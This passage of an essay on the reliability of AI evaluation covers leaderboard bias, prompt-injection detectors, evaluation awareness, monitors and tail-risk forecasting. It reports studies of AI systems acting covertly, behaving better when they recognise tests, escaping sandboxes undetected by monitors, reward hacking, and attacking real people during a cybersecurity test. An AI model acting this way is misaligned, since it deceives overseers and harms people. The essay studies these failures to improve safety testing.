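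The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues give two figures from simulations, about 50 points for 20 versions and about 100 for 10. These can't both come from the same assumptions, since more versions should give a larger gain. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

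If the versions are equally good, a rough calculation supports a figure closer to LMArena's. With 3,000 votes each, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score also brings a real improvement, at least in what Arena's users prefer.

LMArena also says that new votes soon remove the bias. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the system's score as provisional until the system had 2,000 new votes. But if the site pools these with 3,000 earlier votes, three-fifths of the bias remains, or about 7 of the 11 points. Using only votes cast after the release would remove all of the bias.

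*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how many hidden versions it would take to undermine a published lead. That number depends on how similar the versions are, because near-identical systems give a developer fewer chances of a lucky score. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. A lead would then have to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, instead of 1.6, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

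Outsiders can't measure how similar the hidden versions are, and even with full access, the measured similarity depends on how the leaderboard combines its tests. In one family of systems, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but 0.46 for the averaged score that determined the ranking. A small maths test made up 9% of the questions but accounted for 91% of the random variation in that score.

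The evidence for most leads is already too weak for hidden versions to matter much. Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of neighbouring systems on another leaderboard and found that 391 of the leads could easily be due to chance, even if nobody had tested hidden versions. One of the remaining three would lose its support if the developer had tried three versions.

Singh and colleagues also argue that access to Arena's requests lets companies train for the leaderboard. When they raised the share of Arena data in a system's later training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much the system would gain on the live site. ArenaHard scores closely track Arena scores across existing systems, but this may not hold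 for a system trained on Arena data.

### Training towards the time-horizon tasks

METR's time-horizon tasks raise a similar concern. During 2025, leading systems mostly had horizons between one and four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Short descriptions of the tasks were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning. Critics pointed out that a developer could train on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. They did not accuse any developer of doing so deliberately, and developers have commercial reasons to train on such work anyway.

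Solving a few more tasks can noticeably lengthen the horizon. If the 14 tasks were spread evenly between one and four hours on a logarithmic scale, each additional task solved would lengthen it by about 10%. That equals a month of progress when horizons double every seven months.

A system trained in this way actually gets better at the tasks, so its score on them is accurate. But the score becomes a worse predictor of performance on other kinds of work, just as a safety test that resembles a system's training is a worse predictor of behavior in unfamiliar situations. Holding out some of METR's task families would not reveal the problem if developers had trained on tasks similar to those in every family.

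Training aimed at those 14 tasks is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Horizons had been growing since 2019, years before METR published its results, and researchers have found exponential trends on other sets of tasks. Horizons were also still growing fast in METR's November 2026 results, when the leading systems were far beyond four hours. A broader bias towards software tasks with checkable answers is harder to rule out, because METR's headline trend still comes mainly from such tasks.

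## Safety claims tested on familiar situations

A filter for malicious requests, or extra training against deception, can work on every case its developers tried and still fail in situations they didn't try. A clean held-out test can miss this, because held-out cases usually come from the same sources as the cases used in training.

### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different systems that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. On the usual test images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1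 percentage points. On pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary scores were too similar to help a developer much in choosing the copy that would do best on pixelated images.

The copies predicted new images of the ordinary kind well, so they weren't overfitted in the usual sense. The problem can also occur without misspecification, because the model family may contain a system that behaves well in the new conditions while the data don't distinguish it from systems that don't. The same problem arises with the two logistic curves described earlier, which have ceilings of 100 and 1,000 but almost the same early growth. D'Amour and colleagues include an epidemic curve fitted to early case counts among their examples.

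A system might refuse dangerous requests because they are dangerous, or because they resemble the requests it learned to refuse. It would get the same score either way on a test made of requests like the ones it learned from.

A method for making systems safer can also work well on the tasks it was developed on and less well elsewhere. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong system using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong system did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days. On new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics but only 0.47 for code. When Anthropic applied it to a production system, Claude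 Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic noted that the copies tended to exploit quirks of the systems and data they worked with. However, it tried only one simple evaluation on Claude Sonnet 4, so it may have missed a real gain.

### A detector tested on whole new datasets

The clearest measurement of this kind of failure is in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). Fomin trained detectors to identify malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity as it processes them. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets and included requests for harmful content, attempts to bypass a system's safety training, instructions hidden in emails or web data, and ordinary harmless text.

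The main measure was AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen malicious prompt than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Under five-fold cross-validation, with prompts divided at random, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on all the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. The detector therefore ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in the random test and 8.8% when the source was new, about 22 times the error rate.

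The next table compares the detector's accuracy on each dataset's official test prompts with and without training on other prompts from that dataset.

| Dataset | Source seen in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

One likely reason for the gap is that a detector can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. But the gap remained on datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, so single-class datasets can't fully explain it. Fomin also identified 14 influential features that lost at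 least half their weight, or changed sign, when one dataset was left out of training. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

Part of the fall in AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it. The 0.912 figure pools scores from many separately trained detectors, and the best cut-off between "malicious" and "harmless" varied widely among them. Pooling scores on different scales can lower the AUC even if each detector ranks its own prompts well. The variation in cut-offs would still matter in practice, because a developer has to choose a cut-off before seeing the new kind of prompt.

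Fomin repeated the comparison with detectors built on four language models, and the results look much like those of D'Amour's image classifiers. The detectors' cross-validation AUCs were all between 0.996 and 0.999, which gave almost no basis for choosing between them, but with whole datasets held out, their AUCs ranged from 0.829 to 0.920. On one held-out set of attacks against AI agents, the detector built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

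Seven standard remedies, such as weighting some prompts more heavily or removing the directions in the data that identify the source, changed average accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. Commercial-style filters also performed unevenly. LlamaGuard, Meta's filter for harmful conversation, caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 27.4% of instructions hidden in outside data.

### Training against covert actions

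Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied a similar test to safety training in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. It is hard to observe directly, so they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on situations that gave a model reason to act covertly. The models learned to reason from written principles, which forbade covert action and deception, before deciding what to do. The researchers then tested them in 26 held-out evaluations, with more than 180 environments that differed substantially from the training situations. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

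This is much better evidence than a low rate on new examples of the training situations. A system that had only memorised those situations would not be expected to improve across so many different ones. However, the training didn't eliminate covert actions. In another experiment, the team gave a system a hidden goal before applying the same training. The system largely stopped pursuing the goal, but more determined testing still elicited misbehaviour.

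The fall in covert actions is also hard to interpret because the systems sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues altered this reasoning and found that covert actions became less common when the systems were aware of a test and more common when they weren't. They concluded that some of the improvement might come from the systems recognising tests.

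The training that cut o3's rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% probably did more than make o3 recognise tests more often. By a rough calculation, if that were the only change, and o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests to reach 0.4%. That seems high for a system of 2025. The calculation is less reassuring for systems that suspect a test nearly every time.

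### When systems recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a source of misspecification. A safety test usually assumes that the rate of misbehaviour in the test equals the rate in use. If the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured rate is

*m* = *a* *r*ₜ + (1 − *a*)*r*ᵤ,

where *a* is the share of tests it recognises, *r*ₜ is its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and *r*ᵤ is its rate when it takes the situation to be real. Suppose *r*ₜ is 1% and *r*ᵤ is 10%. A system that recognises 20% of tests will have a measured rate of 8.2%. If its successor behaves in exactly the same way but recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate will be 1.9%. A chart of these rates would show misbehaviour falling by more than three-quarters between two generations that are equally dangerous in use.

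AI systems seem to be getting better at recognizing tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (November 2026), METR compared 19 tests of alignment, or whether a system behaves as its developers intend, with 36 tests of capability, and found that recent systems were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in 96% of episodes Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

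A system can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a system's internal activity, and an AI judge then decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier systems. These percentages don't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. cheema argues that without this information readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the rest of the assessment.

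An experiment can measure the effect by changing only what the system is told about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared runs of a task that tempts systems to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

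peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of such tests, where it cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a programming task that nobody had designed as a temptation, but whose marking happened to have flaws, Fable 5.2 did exploit them. peralice's impression was that it lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak marking about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, much of its advantage on the tests would not carry over to ordinary work. The evidence is thin, though. The work took a couple of days, the before-and-after comparison used one environment, and peralice calls all of it tentative.

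Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that systems which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a system's beliefs about what the test is measuring help explain the gap. Systems that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing systems even where they were poor estimates of how often a system would misbehave.

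A test built from real work can reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. When OpenAI replays recorded conversations to test agents, as described in the first section, another language model imitates the tools. Mistakes in that imitation can reveal that the setting is artificial, and as systems get better at noticing them, they may recognize settings that seemed realistic to earlier systems.

### When the belief in a test is wrong

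Misbehaviour in a test can matter even if the system believed that nothing was real, because that belief can be mistaken. Anthropic describes four incidents in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a separate incident at AISI. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. The researchers recreated the situation in simulation and ran it repeatedly. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

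Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the system's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for judging whether a system could behave badly outside a test. Such evidence is less helpful for estimating how often it will, since OpenAI's results show that a test can overstate the rate. Good behaviour in a test that the system recognises is weaker evidence on both questions.

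### Monitors that worked on earlier systems

Developers also rely on monitors, often other AI systems, to catch misbehaviour that training has not prevented. A monitor's track record comes from the systems it has already been used on, so relying on that record for a new system is another extrapolation.

AISI tested this with attempts to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor checked the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, according to 凤凰网. The figure was below 15% for earlier systems and 32% for a newer system whose developer AISI did not name.

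Those percentages leave out the episodes in which the system refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. Which figure matters depends on whether it would refuse as often in real use, and the test gives little evidence about that because the system so often suspected it was being tested. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so neither percentage is an estimate for the public product. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

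Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer who validated a monitor on last year's systems would need to test it again on this year's.

### A measure spoiled by training on it

A measure can also lose its meaning because developers train on it. Suppose a system takes 100 improper shortcuts in every 1,000 tasks and mentions 80 of them in its written reasoning. Its developer then trains it with a penalty for every shortcut it mentions. After training, it takes 90 shortcuts in every 1,000 tasks and mentions 20 of them. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by three-quarters, but the total has fallen by only a tenth.

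Counting only the shortcuts the system openly discussed would greatly overstate the improvement. Before the penalty, these made up most of the shortcuts it took, so counting them was a reasonable way to estimate the total. But a system can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not discussing them, so the count stops tracking the total once developers train on it.

The same relation can weaken without any training. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Penalising the shortcuts themselves doesn't always stop them. In the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Wiblin summarises Christiano's view that systems penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

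### How far safety training carries over

Schoen and colleagues' results are still evidence that safety training can work in situations not used in training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They trained systems to give the same response to a misleading prompt as to a plain one. For example, a system that answers a question correctly should give the same answer after a user insists on a wrong one.

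The usual method is to collect good answers in advance and train the system to reproduce them. Han and colleagues instead had the system write its own answers throughout training, while an unchanged copy, given the plain prompt, scored each word. On new questions, systems trained this way adopted the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the usual method and 15.4% with no such training.

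The test questions covered the same 57 subjects as the training questions, so they tested only a small change from training. Han and colleagues also trained systems to resist disguised harmful requests, using 100 requests for training and 100 different ones from the same collection for testing. They trained a separate attacking system against each defended one so that the attacks could adapt. The defence held about 99% of the time.

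A third experiment trained systems to notice a hazard that the user had not mentioned and warn the user about it, then tested them on different areas of safety from those in the training prompts. This makes it the closest to Fomin's test on new datasets. The new method did at least as well as the usual one on all three systems. Han and colleagues think the usual method tends to make systems memorise the wording of the training examples. If they are right, the training method may affect how far safety carries over as much as the choice of examples does.

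Bad behaviour learned in training also carries over unevenly to new situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two studies. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a system to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst-designed training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Hacker Opus cheated on many other graded tasks but did no worse than ordinary Claude Opus on alignment tests that had nothing to do with grading. For instance, it still refused to help with terrorism. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

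Ordinary alignment tests would have immediately revealed the damage that bad training did to Evans's system, but an evaluator who gave Hacker Opus only those tests would have concluded that its bad training had done no harm. In either case, the evaluator could not have known which kind of system it was before running a wider set of tests.

### Three conditions for a safety claim

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes three conditions that a test must meet before its result supports a claim about behaviour in use:

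- Statistical sufficiency: the test has enough cases to detect a difference that matters.
- Distributional validity: the test cases represent those the system will meet in use.
- Structural generalization: the result holds beyond the particular wording and attacks in the test.

Fomin's detector shows that a large sample guarantees little by itself. With 105,000 prompts, its AUC on held-out datasets has a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915. The cross-validated AUC of 0.996 came from the same collection but measured performance only on familiar sources. Schoen and colleagues' main result did not need a very large sample. About 50 independent runs before training and 50 after would usually be enough to detect a fall from 13% to 0.4%, though repeated runs in one environment are not fully independent. Sample size becomes the main obstacle when failures are too rare to appear in the test.

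Kaur checked whether test cases represent real use by comparing two well-known collections of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real conversations. On a scale where 1 means identical, prompts within the collections had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19, but their similarity to the real conversations was only about 0.06. Kaur points out that those conversations represent ordinary use. The collections could still be close to real attacks, but there is no large public set of real attacks to compare them with.

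Evaluation awareness means the same condition has failed, because a system can recognise a test only if the test differs from real use in some way. A comparison of wording may miss that difference, so a high similarity score wouldn't rule out evaluation awareness.

Holding out whole datasets, environments or domains tests the third condition. In such tests, Fomin's detector lost much of its accuracy, while Schoen and colleagues' training kept most of its benefit. But a held-out group tests only the kind of novelty it contains, so Hacker Opus could have passed in any number of new domains as long as none involved grading.

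A measure spoiled by training, as in the invented example of the shortcuts, does not fit neatly under any of the three conditions. More cases, more realistic tasks and more varied tasks would all give the same misleading impression if the evaluator still counted only openly discussed shortcuts. The conditions concern which cases a test includes, so meeting them does not ensure that what the test counts still reflects what people care about.

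Another part of Kaur's paper does address this. It recommends a positive control, which means trying the test on a system known to have the fault. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the test exposes a faulty system, and *q*₀ the chance that it flags an acceptable one. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by

(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁).

The odds rise ninefold if *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, but don't change if both are 0.9. The ordinary alignment tests did not distinguish Hacker Opus, in effect a positive control, from regular Opus, so a clean result on them is almost no evidence about whether a system cheats when graded.

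According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Even a good detection rate may not apply to the system in question, because a reference system with a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that developed the fault by itself, or worse at recognising when it is being tested. Redwood Research makes a similar point about exercises in which investigators look for planted faults. The investigators have often succeeded, but it is unclear how far that success transfers to real systems, and in one recent exercise they failed to identify the faulty system.

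## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

If an AI system's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. If the system gives 10,000 acceptable answers in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 3/10,000, which allows 300 failures in a million uses. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this "rule of three" in 1983.

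The bound is the highest failure rate the test doesn't rule out, so the true rate may be much lower. But a test can often find no failures even when the rate is above zero. A system that fails once in 10,000 tries would get through 2,100 prompts without failing 81% of the time.

Prompts written from the same template tend to fail together, which breaks the assumption of independence. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 prompts count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1,000 failures per million. The bound also assumes that the test prompts resemble those in deployment. Kaur points out that without some link between the two, a test with no failures puts no limit on the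 failure rate in deployment.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

Even a correct failure rate for single tries can be a poor guide to what happens when users try again. Two systems could both fail on average once in 1,000 single tries. In system A, every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each try. In system B, 1% of prompts fail on a tenth of tries and the rest never fail. The table gives the share of prompts that have failed at least once after repeated tries.

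| Tries per prompt | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

A test that tries each prompt once can't distinguish these systems, however many prompts it includes. A forecaster who assumes that all prompts are equally risky will fit the single-try results of both systems perfectly, but the forecast for 1,000 tries on system B will be 63 times too high. Retrying the prompts that failed would reveal this misspecification with little extra testing, because they would fail again 10% of the time in system B and only 0.1% of the time in system A.

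In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open systems to measure how much repeated tries matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in a single try, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Another AI system judged the answers, and even rare mistakes could add up over so many tries. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as failures even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

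### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

If a system solves a problem with probability *p* per try, the chance that it remains unsolved after *k* tries is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially. But researchers have found that the average failure rate over a set of problems often falls much more slowly, as a power law in *k*. The same is true of repeated attempts to get past a system's safety training, where "solving" means drawing out a harmful answer.

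Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the two findings are compatible. Suppose the problems' values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share still unsolved after *k* tries is then

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1),

or 10% after 9 tries, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Each problem's own chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially, but the ones that remain are increasingly those with a tiny *p*.

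More generally, if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), the unsolved share eventually falls as *k*^(−*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law implies this kind of spread. Neither of the invented systems has such a spread. The share of prompts that have never failed falls exponentially in system A and levels off at 99% in system B.

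The theory also explains an exception in the published attack results. Attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law. All 159 harmful prompts worked within the permitted number of tries, so the set contained no nearly impossible prompts to slow the average. The exponent therefore depends on the prompts chosen as well as the system. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because test designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns.

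They recommend fitting the distribution of *p* first and calculating the curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve directly. On real data, they checked only that the two methods roughly agreed when given all the results. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to predict attack success after 1,000 tries from the results of 100. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

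Feng and colleagues describe the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Every such curve implies that each prompt will eventually fail. If some prompts never fail, as in system B, the forecast will be too high for a large enough number of tries. A hundred tries without a failure can't distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000.

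### Extending the tail to deployment

Most prompts in deployment are new, so a developer also needs to know how risky the worst of them will be. Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts the first section introduced, estimate this from a small test set as follows:

1. For each test prompt, measure *p*, the probability that the system produces the unwanted output.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit.
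3. Rank the scores. With *m* test prompts, a share of roughly *i*/*m* of all prompts should score at least as high as the *i*-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten highest scores, where *S* is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. For a deployment of *n* prompts, set *S* to 1/*n*. The line gives a score of −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability.

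Suppose the line gives the riskiest prompt in 100 a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 a one-in-10,000 chance. If *p* is the riskiest prompt's chance of failure, each tenfold increase in prompts then divides −ln *p* by 1.5. The forecast for *p* is about 0.2% in a deployment of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% in 100,000 and 6.5% in a million.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three forms. One of them, the Gumbel form, has a tail in which ln *S* falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this form partly by analogy with scaling laws for training loss, which makes it reasonable to try but doesn't prove that it applies.

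The fitted tail also gives the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

### How the forecasts did on held-out prompts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests to four Claude systems and compared it with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale that Jones and colleagues used.

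| Quantity forecast | Straight tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
| Share of prompts above a set failure probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |

The bell curve did worse because most of the scores it fits are poor evidence about the extreme ones. The straight tail's errors were still large. Its forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average in the table, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method did better with more test prompts. Its forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

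In a separate test, a Claude system chose between an acceptable and a misaligned action under many different standing instructions. When no test instruction had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecast for the worst instruction was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. This advantage is much smaller than the one in the table.

Most of the tests on harmful requests used the probability of one fixed wording of the harmful answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. Angell and colleagues criticise this substitute and estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the system and correct for the difference, which needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing from the original system.

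Angell and colleagues used these estimates to forecast the worst-case risk on unseen prompts accurately. But their data were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, which they divided at random, so almost every request had rewordings among both the prompts used for the estimates and the unseen ones. The test was not trivial, because rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, but it does not show how well the forecast would work for new kinds of request.

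### What breaks the straight tail

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' method on other systems and separated three sources of error: chance variation in the highest test scores, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of prompt that the test set happens to miss.

A missed kind of prompt is the most dangerous of these because the test scores show no sign of it. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will almost certainly contain several. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them.

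Schwarzer and Niekum used real prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. For all eleven open systems they tried, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. These factors overstate the usual error because they come from fits to only 44 prompts and from the deployment size with the worst result for each system.

The method can also err in the other direction. In another experiment, with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, probably because some scores were approaching an upper limit. For a similar measure of offensive words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin learned from one test.

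Chance variation remains large because the line uses so few points. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such methods generally rely on a small part of the sample. Fitting the line to more scores reduces the noise but includes a longer stretch of the tail, which may be less straight. On one of Schwarzer and Niekum's scores, fitting the line to 500 points instead of 10 made the average error about six times as large. As with the straight line and the quartic, the forecaster must choose between overfitting a few points and misspecifying the shape of many.

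A standard goodness-of-fit test doesn't help much with that choice. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied the tail index, which is zero for a straight tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a system's inputs seemed to raise the index of its toxicity scores by 0.28, and the fits passed the test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. By the usual large-sample formula, an index estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, so ten scores are too few to tell whether the tail is straight.

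Zhou also found that capping scores at 1 can make a tail look much heavier than it is. After a transformation removed the cap, the index was between 0 and −0.18 for all four systems. This gives some support to Jones and colleagues, whose score removes the cap in a similar way, although Zhou did not test their forecasts. For two of the four systems, the index was clearly below zero, so a straight-line forecast would tend to be too high.

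All these tests draw the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by common measures of overall similarity and still differ enormously in their riskiest prompts, because a couple of prompts in a very large deployment hardly affect an average. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase.

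Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the system so that its tail is easier to forecast. On held-out sets of toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, and the system still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. An earlier, stronger version ruined the systems, although it seemed to lower the worst risk by dozens of orders of magnitude. Most of the replies the researchers checked consisted largely of asterisks, which counted as safe because the score depended only on whether the first word was offensive.

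## Designing a held-out test of a claim

Anyone checking a claim about AI can avoid many of these faults by settling the details of the test before seeing the results. The same steps work for capability and safety claims:

1. State the claim and the decision that depends on it. "AI progress is exponential" is too vague to fail a test, but "the 50% time horizon will double every four months until the end of 2028" could fail one. The decision determines how large an error matters.
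2. Hold out data in the direction of the extrapolation. That means the largest systems for a claim about scale, the latest dates for a claim about the future, and whole task families or kinds of situation for a claim about unfamiliar work. A random sample would mostly test interpolation.
3. Choose the rival model families and a simple baseline, such as "no change". A forecast can be accurate and still be no better than a guess anyone could have made.
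4. Choose the score and the result that will count as failure. Otherwise the forecaster can pick whichever measure of error makes the forecast look best.
5. Simulate the test under each rival. If it would often favour the wrong one, a pass means little.
6. Seal the held-out data and limit how often anyone can score against them, because each score reveals something about the answers.
7. Report every variant tried, including the abandoned ones, so that readers can allow for luck in the best result.
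8. Set an expiry date, and list events that would end the claim sooner, such as a leak or a new training method. A result for one generation of systems is only an extrapolation for the next.

Epoch AI followed several of these steps when it compared eight curves. A simulation beforehand could also have shown that WeirdML V2 had too little early data to make detecting a change of slope likely.

### Testing whether the doubling time is shrinking

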